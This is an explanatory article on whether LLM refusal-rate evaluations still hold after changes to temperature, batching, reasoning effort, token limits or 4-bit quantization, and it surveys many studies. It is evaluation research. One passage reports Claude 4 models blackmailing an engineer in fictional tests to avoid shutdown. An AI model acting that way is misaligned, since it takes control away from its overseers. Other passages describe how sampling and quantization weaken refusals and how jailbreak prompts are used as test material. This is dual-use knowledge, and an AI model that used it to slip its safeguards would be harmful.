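# How far a safety evaluation result carries across configuration changes

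## What a safety evaluation result applies to

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how the model responds to requests it should decline, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and customers and regulators rely on them. Each result comes from running the model under particular settings, but most people who use the model run it under different ones.

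Suppose a developer tests a new model at full precision, with 16 bits of storage for each weight (the learned numbers that make up the model). The engineers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), to zero, so that it always picks the most likely one. They send it 100 harmful requests, one at a time and with no documents attached, and it declines 97. Another company then compresses the model to 4 bits per weight so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and sells it as an office assistant that searches a customer's files and answers from what it finds. The company cites the 97 percent refusal rate on its sales page, but nobody has measured the rate for the assistant. It may be the same, or it may differ by half a point or by thirty, and the original test results aren't enough to tell which.

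### How an evaluation produces a rate

Evaluators send each prompt in a set to the model under fixed settings and collect the responses. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each response as safe, harmful or a refusal. The result is the share of responses with a given label. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a full-scale example. It includes a written standard for what counts as a violation, the prompts, a group of language models trained to apply the standard, and a method for turning their labels into grades. People rate a small percentage of the responses to check the judging models.

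The refusal rate is the share of test prompts that the model declines to answer. The harm rate is the share that it answers with harmful content. Many papers call the harm rate the attack success rate, even when the prompts are plain requests rather than attacks. The two rates need not add up to 100 percent. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) has judges choose between refusal, compliance and a partial answer hedged with warnings, and a response can also ramble or miss the point. A change that makes a model less competent can therefore lower its harm rate without making it more careful.

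A model that refused every request would have a perfect harm rate but be useless, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Measuring over-refusal requires its own set of harmless prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how often one model, run at three numerical precisions, refused harmful requests or steered away from them, and how often it complied with harmless ones.

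### The configuration and the served system

The configuration is everything besides the trained weights that affects a model's answers. In the example of the office assistant, it might differ from the developer's test like this:

| Part of the configuration | Developer's test | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 16 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0 | temperature 0.7 |
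| System prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) | none | two pages from the vendor |
| Retrieved documents | none | passages from the customer's files |
| Scaffold (software that calls tools, splits tasks or feeds outputs back to the model) | none | a search loop |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | off | on |
| Serving software | the developer's own | a cloud provider's |

Storing a model in fewer bits, known as quantization, rounds each weight slightly and so changes the weights. Precision still counts as part of the configuration here because sellers treat the compressed copy as the same model and sell it under the same name. The filters can also make the product safer than the test suggested.

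Official guidance already asks evaluators to record most of this. *Best Practice* (2026), a joint work of nine countries and the European Union from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks them to document the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the provider, any known serving details and whether safeguards were on. It also warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for instance through quantization or a badly configured chat template (the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins). However, the guidance covers capability tests and explicitly excludes refusal testing.

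The served system is the weights and configuration together, as a user encounters them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, illustrate how it differs from the model alone with two imagined medical assistants. Testing the bare model could not distinguish them, because they are built on identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first response. The other has a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it commits to an answer.

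It helps to write an evaluation result with everything it depends on in view:

R(weights, configuration, prompts, judge)

R can stand for any of the rates above. It is an estimate, because another batch of prompts of the same kind, or another run of the same batch, would give a slightly different number. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define attack success rates in much the same way, using a system, its configuration settings, a set of prompts and a judge. They stress the difference between the observed rate and the underlying probability it is supposed to estimate. Vishwarupe and colleagues also include the user population and the oversight around a product in their formula. R reflects users only through the prompts, which stand in for what people will really ask.

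The 97 percent on the sales page is a value of R for one set of arguments. Whether it carries over to the assistant is a question about what happens when one argument changes and the others stay put. With *w* for the weights, *c* and *c′* for the old and new configurations, *P* for the prompts and *J* for the judge, the result carries over if

|R(*w*, *c′*, *P*, *J*) − R(*w*, *c*, *P*, *J*)| ≤ δ

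where δ is the equivalence margin, the largest change that will still count as no meaningful change. Evaluators have to fix δ before the test, since almost any difference can look tolerable to someone who has already seen it and has a product to ship.

### Flips and shifts

A shift is a change in the overall rate between two configurations, in percentage points. A flip is a change of label on one prompt between two runs or two configurations. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 test prompts harmfully and the other 80 safely. After compression, 10 of the 20 harmful answers become safe and 10 of the 80 safe answers become harmful. There are 20 flips, but the harm rate is still 20 percent, so the shift is zero.

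If *a* prompts out of *n* flip to harmful and *b* flip to safe, the shift is (*a* − *b*)/*n* and the flip rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n*. A large shift requires flips, but the shift can be zero even when many prompts flip. The term "flip" comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which used it for compressed models whose right answers turned wrong, and wrong answers right, in roughly equal numbers.

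If the ten new harmful answers concern poisons and the ten new safe ones concern song lyrics, the product is more dangerous even though the rate has not changed. A vendor whose customers work with chemicals would also see a rise in harmful answers that the benchmark did not show, because their questions fall mostly among the prompts whose answers became harmful. The rate alone is nearly enough for a product whose users ask much the same things as the test prompts, and Dutta and colleagues concede something similar about accuracy.

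Flips also occur when the configuration hasn't changed, since a model running above temperature zero can answer the same prompt differently each time. A count of flips between two configurations therefore means little without a count of flips between two runs of the original configuration. The count also depends on the counting method. Larsen treats a prompt as flipped if any of its runs received a different label from the others, so a prompt run twenty times has many more chances to flip than one run twice.

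### What a changed score can mean

Suppose someone tests the office assistant and finds a higher harm rate than the developer reported. The model may be behaving differently, giving usable instructions where it used to decline, which is the possibility a buyer cares about. The test may instead now be measuring something else, or the difference may be due to chance.

A test can change what it measures without anyone touching the prompts or the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for judge error. If *h* is the true harm rate, *t* the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, then the rate it reports will be, on average,

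*t* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)

Suppose the true harm rate is 5 percent, and the judge catches 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. The reported harm rate will be about 6.4 percent. If the assistant then starts quoting company files, and its longer, stranger answers lead the judge to wrongly flag 6 percent of harmless responses, the reported rate rises to 10.2 percent even though the true rate is still 5 percent. The judge's errors can also hide a real increase in harm. If the true rate rises to 8 percent, but the judge catches only 55 percent of harmful responses because the answers are longer, and still wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, the reported rate falls slightly, from 6.4 to 6.2 percent. Using the same judge for both configurations does not remove this problem. Evaluators still need to check the judge against human labels separately for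 each configuration.

A safety score also depends on the form of the question. As Gringras (2026) notes in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a benchmark may ask a multiple-choice question and record the letter the model picks, or ask the same question in open-ended form and have another model grade the reply. He attributes the gap between two such scores to the measurement, not to the model's safety. A scaffold that rewrites or splits up prompts can switch a question from one form to the other in the middle of a test, without the evaluator noticing.

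Evaluators also differ in what they count. Some record one response per prompt, while others sample many and count the attack as successful if any response is harmful. A prompt with a 2 percent chance of producing a harmful response on each try has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one in 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such figures to running a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other. Adding patients would not fix that trial, and the flaw would not show up in a confidence interval.

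Chance affects a result through the choice of prompts, the random sampling of responses, and the judge, which may label near-identical responses differently. Larsen notes that a test with one response per prompt assumes that this response is representative. Evaluators can use statistical tests and repeated runs to distinguish chance from a real shift.

### Why refusals may not carry over

Apart from any measurement problems, a model can behave differently across configurations even though its weights and safety training are the same, or very nearly. This can happen because developers carry out safety training on only some kinds of input.

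*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in Anthropic's own training. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the training environments meant to make them harmless were chats with a user, without tool calls. The models later misbehaved in fictional scenarios where they acted through tools, in some cases blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers now think gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. They hypothesize that where such training is sparse, a model falls back on habits from pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic has since added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the training.

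This is one company's explanation of its own models, and it concerns harmful actions more than refusals. Safety training can still carry over to settings it didn't cover. In the same work, training on a small set of chats in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas improved its conduct with tools, although the chats involved no tools. How far training carries over seems to depend on what it taught as well as on the settings it covered.

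The other reason is that a model writes a reply one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. A reply that opens with "I cannot" will almost always continue as a refusal, because such sentences usually do in ordinary text. A reply that opens with "Sure, here is" tends to supply what the user asked for. The first few tokens therefore largely determine whether the model refuses or complies.

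Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training takes a shortcut by changing mainly the first few tokens of a reply, which they called shallow safety alignment. They compared models before and after safety training, token by token, and found the differences concentrated at the start of the reply. Models with no safety training became much safer when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal. The usual training methods make this shortcut easy to learn. People who write example answers do not write replies that begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. When a developer instead rewards or penalises the model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces harmful text later in the reply, so the training has almost nothing there to correct. *Rethinking Deep Alignment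 Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds a mathematical argument that the training signal is stronger for early tokens because they influence every later prediction.

Qi and colleagues studied models that reply without first writing out their reasoning. Many current models do write out reasoning first, which should give them time to reconsider, but Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found little sign that they do so in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* In the open-weight models they studied, they could usually predict from the model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning whether the final answer would be a refusal. The signal became strong only as the model finished reading its input. If this holds more widely, the sensitive point has moved from the start of the reply to the start of the reasoning, and a system prompt or retrieved document, as part of the input,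 has had its effect before the reasoning begins.

Suppose that, on a borderline request, a model gives a refusing first token a probability of 55 percent and a complying one 45 percent, and that the rest of the reply follows the opening. At temperature zero the model refuses every time, and at temperature one it complies in about 45 tries out of 100. Now suppose quantization shifts the probabilities to 49 percent for refusing and 51 percent for complying. At temperature one, compliance rises only to about 51 tries out of 100, which hardly anyone would notice. At temperature zero, the model now complies every time. For a flagrant request, where the refusing token starts at 99.9 percent, a similar shift has almost no effect. Dutta and colleagues similarly explain that an answer to an exam question is most likely to flip when the two best options were nearly tied. A set of flagrant prompts can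 therefore give the same refusal rate under two configurations that treat borderline requests quite differently.

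## Sampling temperature, random seeds and reasoning settings

Temperature is the easiest part of a configuration to change because it is one number in each request to the model. The vendor of the office assistant can raise it from 0 to 0.7 without changing anything else. How much this changes the refusal rate depends on how close the model was to complying at temperature 0.

### What temperature does to a refusal

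At each step a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities. With *z*ᵢ for the logit of token *i* and *T* for the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The random seed initialises the random number generator, so the same seed and probabilities give the same draws. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which makes the most likely token even more likely, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

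Suppose a model's first token either opens a refusal or opens a compliant answer, with only one candidate token for each, and the refusing token's logit is higher by 3. The probability of compliance at temperature *T* is then 1 / (1 + exp(3/*T*)), which is 4.7 percent at temperature 1, 0.25 percent at 0.5, and zero at 0.

If the complying token leads by 3 logits instead, the model complies every time at temperature zero and 95.3 percent of the time at temperature 1, so a higher temperature makes the model slightly safer on this prompt. A benchmark's harm rate averages over both kinds of prompt, so it can stay level or even fall while the answers to individual prompts become much less predictable.

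Other sampling settings can undo the effect of temperature. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to *p* and discards the rest. In the first example, at temperature 1, the refusing token alone has 95.3 percent of the probability, so a top-p of 0.95 discards the complying token and compliance drops from 4.7 percent to zero. Ri and colleagues ran four open-weight reasoning models at their developers' published defaults, with temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0. Three used a top-p of 0.95, and the other left it off.

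### How often labels flip

Larsen made the most direct measurement of how seeds and temperature affect refusals, first in December 2025 and with slightly revised figures in October 2026. He gave 876 plainly harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each. He used no system prompt and turned top-p off. Each model gave 20 responses per request, making 70,080 in all, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

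Between 18 and 28 percent of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 responses. Some of those flips come from mixing temperatures, so Larsen also counted flips among the five responses at each temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
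| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The share of responses that complied did not rise in the same way, and was lowest, at 3 percent, at temperature 1.0. Larsen suspects that the models were becoming less coherent at that temperature, not more careful. Another possible reason is that, because of how softmax sampling works, prompts that a model nearly always answers at temperature zero get some refusals at higher temperatures.

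The flips were also concentrated in certain subjects. For 89 percent of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, no label covered 16 or more of the 20 responses. The same was true of 22 percent of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but a benchmark without copyright requests would probably show fewer flips. When he counted partial answers as refusals instead of using three labels, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9 percent to 11.4 percent.

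Larsen measured how often a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label for its prompt. The match rate was 92.5 percent when he pooled all four temperatures. At a fixed temperature, it ranged from 98.7 percent at zero to 90.3 percent at 1.0. He recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, five at 0.7 and above, and ten for a test that pools temperatures.

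The advice to take five responses per prompt is weaker than it looks, because the majority label at each temperature came from only five responses. A sample of five therefore has to agree with that label, and testing whether five are enough would require more seeds. These sample sizes are also meant for labeling single prompts, and comparing two configurations requires a separate calculation.

Tests on small open models can show that sampling changes whether a model refuses. Any model that samples from a softmax, whatever its size, will sometimes flip on a request where refusing and complying are nearly tied. But the number of requests that close depends on the model's training, so these tests can't show how many there are for a frontier model. Larsen leaves the question open for larger and closed models.

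### Why an average understates exposure

A majority label hides rare failures. If a model refuses a request 17 times out of 20, the majority label is "refusal", but a user who keeps asking will probably get an answer. If each response has probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2 percent and *n* at 50, this gives the 64 percent mentioned earlier. The prompt whose refusing token leads by 3 logits shows how strongly temperature affects this figure:

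| Temperature | Harm per try | At least one harmful answer in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.7% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 12% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 reduces the harm rate on this prompt by less than five percentage points, but it cuts the chance of at least one harmful response in 50 tries from near certainty to about one in eight.

Two models with the same harm rate can also differ in how many prompts get a harmful answer over repeated tries. Suppose one model has a 2 percent chance of answering each of 100 test prompts harmfully, while another always answers the same two harmfully and the rest safely. A test with one response per prompt gives both a harm rate of about 2 percent. After 50 tries at every prompt, the first model will have answered about 64 of them harmfully at least once, and the second will have answered two.

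Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one compliant response in 20. He estimated that a user would need two tries to get a compliant response from the median combination. This estimate leaves out most of the rare failures, because a prompt with a 2 percent chance of compliance has a 67 percent chance of producing no compliant responses in 20 tries.

Failures add up in the same way in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. A customer with 10,000 similar turns would have about a 58 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. For deliberate attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports success against a budget of *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them.

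### Why temperature zero still varies

In practice, output still varies at temperature zero, although that setting should make a test exactly repeatable and remove this risk for any prompt where refusal is the most likely response. When Larsen ran each prompt five times at zero, Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical texts for 73 percent of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18 percent.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model does a very large number of additions for each token, so a different order can change the logits slightly.

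*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the nondeterminism comes mainly from batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user controls. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order.

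Horace He sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When he used software that keeps the order of additions fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

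Hardware also affects results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. At a common 16-bit precision, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. At 32-bit precision, its accuracy did not vary. The two models that did not reason before answering varied by less than 2 points. A long chain of reasoning gives a small numerical difference more chances to change a token, which can change everything after it.

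These experiments measured text and accuracy. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared refusals on the same prompts at temperature zero under different batching. In a first test on three small models, automatic scoring suggested that 0.51 percent of safety labels flipped. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate flips by hand and found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16 percent. Most of the others came from scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as something else.

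Across 15 models, the flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent. Of the flips, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance. Kadadekar also reran 55 candidate flips from the first test on one server. Twenty-two flipped again with standard software, and none did with batch-invariant software.

His rates are far below the 5 to 12 percent that Larsen found at temperature zero. Larsen counted differently, looking for any disagreement among five responses and using three labels. Larsen's judge also gave mixed labels to some sets of five identical texts, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 flips he counted for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero. Comparing labels on identical texts can't reveal when a judge labels two wordings of the same refusal differently, an error that Kadadekar found often. Larsen's figures at temperature zero are therefore better read as a measure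 of the whole test's instability, including the judge's, than of how often the model's behavior changes.

Rounding noise, like the small shifts from quantization, matters mainly for borderline requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the noise had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on those near 0 or 1.

Fixing the seed does not help here. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random draw, and that stable numerical results require changes to the serving software. Those changes slow SGLang, a widely used serving program, by about 34 percent on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

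### Reasoning effort and token limits

Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they think before answering. In August 2026 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a slider for this reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update, the company ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings in deployment, because most use happens there, and its capability tests at the highest. The safety scores therefore don't cover the higher settings that users can choose with the slider.

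That would be a cautious choice if more thinking always made a model safer. Some evidence suggests that it helps. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer under attack, the attack success rate fell towards zero in many cases, though with important exceptions. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that higher reasoning effort increased refusals, although some unsafe answers remained.

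Other experiments found the reverse. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) compared three Qwen3 models with thinking switched off and on, using 2,000 harmful prompts. With thinking on, the harm rate rose from 35.4 to 41.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3 to 35.6 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 30.9 to 41.5 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. *SafeRBench* (2025) made the same comparison within the Qwen3 family and found that thinking made the smallest and largest models riskier but mid-sized models safer.

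Ri and colleagues also measured over-refusal. They sampled 32 responses per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and compared the majority labels. Between 70 and 97 percent of prompts kept the same label. With thinking on, the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

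On this evidence, thinking mostly makes a model more likely to comply or more likely to refuse, depending on the model. A test that reports only the harm rate would count more compliance as a loss of safety and more refusal as a gain. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests another explanation for the disagreement, that extra computation helps most when training has already made a model robust. This could be why OpenAI's models benefited and several open models did not, but the experiments also used different attacks and judges, so the cause is still unclear.

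Whether users can see the reasoning also matters. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust too, but that it made them less robust when the reasoning was accessible. If a vendor decides to display the model's reasoning, a safety test needs to judge that reasoning as well, even if the final answers stay the same.

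The name of an effort setting is a poor guide to how much a model reasons. In *BiasTrace* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote an average of 24 tokens of reasoning at low effort and 86 at medium, and at least half of its low-effort responses had no reasoning. The model gave fewer biased answers at medium effort than at low, but effort may not affect refusals in the same way.

Token limits can also change refusals, because they can cut the thinking short. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal signal of refusal in poorly aligned reasoning models and found that it dropped sharply at the end of the thinking. The models refused more often when their thinking was ended early. A limit on the whole response can instead cut off a harmful answer before it reaches anything usable, so that the judge labels it safe. To guard against this, Ri and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens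 for thinking. When a model ran out, they closed the thinking and gave it up to 1,024 more tokens to answer, which fewer than 1 percent of responses needed. A vendor who sets a much lower limit to save money can't assume that the refusal rate from such a test still applies.

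## Quantization

Chat models that run on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of a 16-bit original. Free software can make a copy with a single command, so the person who makes it is often not the developer who tested the model. The copy takes up about a quarter of the space and does nearly as well on capability tests. Researchers disagree about whether the copy refuses the same requests as the original, and two audits from June 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions.

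### Rounding a weight to four bits

Four bits can represent sixteen different values, so every weight in a 4-bit model has to be one of sixteen numbers. The software picks a separate set of sixteen for each small group of weights, often 64 of them. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rounding step (PTQ stands for post-training quantization) as

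Q(*w*) = *s* × round((*w* − *z*) / *s*) + *z*

where *w* is the weight, *s* is the scale, meaning the gap between neighbouring allowed values, and *z* is the zero-point, which in the example below is the lowest allowed value.

Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced values leave fifteen gaps, so the step size *s* is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.137 lies 8.74 steps above the bottom of the range. The software rounds this to 9 and stores it. When the model runs, the software converts the 9 back to 9 × 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.15, which is 0.013 too high. No rounding error in this group can exceed half a step, or 0.025. Using 8 bits would allow 256 values and make the steps 17 times smaller.

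The file also stores *s* and *z* for every group. If each takes 16 bits, they add half a bit per weight in a group of 64, so this "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight.

The common formats differ in how they choose the rounded values. Round-to-nearest treats every weight separately, as in the example. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far, using a sample of calibration text. AWQ uses calibration text to find the inputs with the strongest signals, then rescales the weights that multiply them so that those weights lose less in rounding. The k-quants, a family of formats for the GGUF files that the program llama.cpp runs, give more bits to the parts of a model that seem most sensitive.

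Because of this mixing, a file's label is only a rough guide to its precision. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured a "4-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B at 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" version at 2.8.

### From rounding errors to refusals

An error of 0.013 in one weight makes no visible difference, but nearly every weight has an error, and together they move the logits. Ferrara models the combined effect as random noise. If the model's preferred token leads its rival by *m* logits, and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the chance that rounding reverses their order is

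Φ(−*m* / *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step size and therefore *σ*. With *σ* at 0.5, a refusing token that leads by half a logit loses its lead 16 percent of the time, and one that leads by 3 logits loses it about once in a billion. With one bit fewer, the figures are 31 percent and 0.13 percent.

This account predicts that quantization will mostly worsen failures a model already has. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested that prediction on agents that call tools, and reports that the quantized models' mistakes were nearly always of kinds the originals already made, with only 0.18 percent new. For example, Gemma 4 sometimes invented plausible tools at full precision, and did so more often after quantization. By the same reasoning, a model that often complies with harmful requests has many near-ties, and should lose more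 refusals when quantized than a model that rarely complies.

### Two audits with different answers

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ, and at 4 bits with AWQ. They used six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, and a panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 responses. Quantizing to 4 bits left the harm rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before quantization. Its harm rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent, as the noise model would predict.

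Temperature had a larger effect on individual answers. Among the more vulnerable models, the flip rate reached 53.0 percent at temperature 1.0, even where the average harm rate changed only modestly. Prasad and Pal also tested whether quantization and higher temperature compound, meaning that together they raise the harm rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Their compounding index ran from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, so the combined effect was usually smaller than that sum. They conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

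Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, was testing a shortcut that many vendors take, which is to check a compressed model's general quality and assume that its safety has survived too. He compared 51 combinations of model and precision, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Quality meant how closely the replies matched reference answers and how coherent they were. He looked for builds (a build is one particular quantized copy) whose quality had dropped by no more than 2 points while their refusal rate had fallen by at least 10. There were nine:

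| Format | Builds tested | Quality held, refusals fell by 10 points or more | Largest change in refusal rate by the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (GGUF) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K (GGUF) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M (GGUF) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M (GGUF) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (GGUF) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (GGUF) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

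The worst result was for Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell 68.2 points while its quality score rose. That drop is larger than any change the judge recorded for a GPTQ build because Kadadekar measured refusal in more than one way. For one Q4_K_M build, phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. The small changes in the Q4_K_M row are therefore those measured using the judge's labels, and his protocol still rejected one of those six builds. To check the judge, he had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 items. It agreed on 89.9 percent, and none of the dangerous builds changed category.

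The rising quality scores are also misleading. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which reports the same figures, attributes the gains of the two 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B builds to degenerate, repetitive output that happens to score well. Someone reading the replies might have noticed the problem, but a vendor who looks only at the scores would still be misled. This explanation does not cover the losses of 12 to 23 points in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

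Kadadekar also created a screening index to identify builds that need a full safety test. In builds that had lost refusals, the remaining refusals tended to be longer and have more varied openings. The index adds up four changes from the original model: how often refusals use the most common opening, how many different openings there are, how evenly refusals are spread across those openings, and how long refusals are. It weights each change in proportion to how strongly that change correlated with lost refusals.

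With a cutoff of 0.10, the index sent all nine dangerous builds and one near miss to full testing, and put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group. The best single feature caught nine of those ten. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 builds. Leaving out one build at a time and refitting the weights gave the same result, but this doesn't test the choice of features or cutoff. He advises recalibrating the index before using it on other software. The index also requires a build's replies to harmful requests, so a vendor must already have run part of a refusal test to use it.

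The format names can't explain why the two audits found different results. Prasad and Pal's 4-bit builds, which were mostly harmless, used AWQ, the same format in which three of Kadadekar's five builds lost refusals.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes an experiment on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, designed to distinguish two explanations of how 4-bit quantization might weaken refusal. The first is that refusal is fragile, so any disturbance to the weights as large as the rounding errors might weaken it. Audits would then disagree because some models are more fragile than others. The second is that the exact pattern of the rounding errors might matter.

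Kaya ran each model in two settings, both with greedy decoding. In the first, the model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written, and continued from there. In the second, it received 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around safety training) and wrote the whole reply itself. Kaya compared every 4-bit result with an 8-bit one. The 8-bit models predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but in the first setting the labels of 3 to 10 percent of prompts still flipped. The flips nearly cancelled, leaving net shifts of at most 1.2 points, so a few flips after quantization are not a sign of damage.

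At 4 bits, the shifts in the rate of harmful or compliant answers were:

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening supplied | +6.2 points | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model opens its own reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of the changes were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply on 24.2 percent of requests, up from 18.0 percent (+6.2 points), and Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreaks, down from 45.0 percent (−10.3 points). In an exploratory comparison, Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

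To find out where the two shifts came from, Kaya used the rounding error of every weight to build altered copies of the original models. Some had half or twice the error, and one had the error with its sign reversed. Six others had random errors of the same size, made either by shuffling the real errors within each group or by drawing new ones from a normal distribution.

| What Kaya added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, own opening |
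|---|---|---|
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 points | −5.8 |
| The rounding error (the 4-bit build) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
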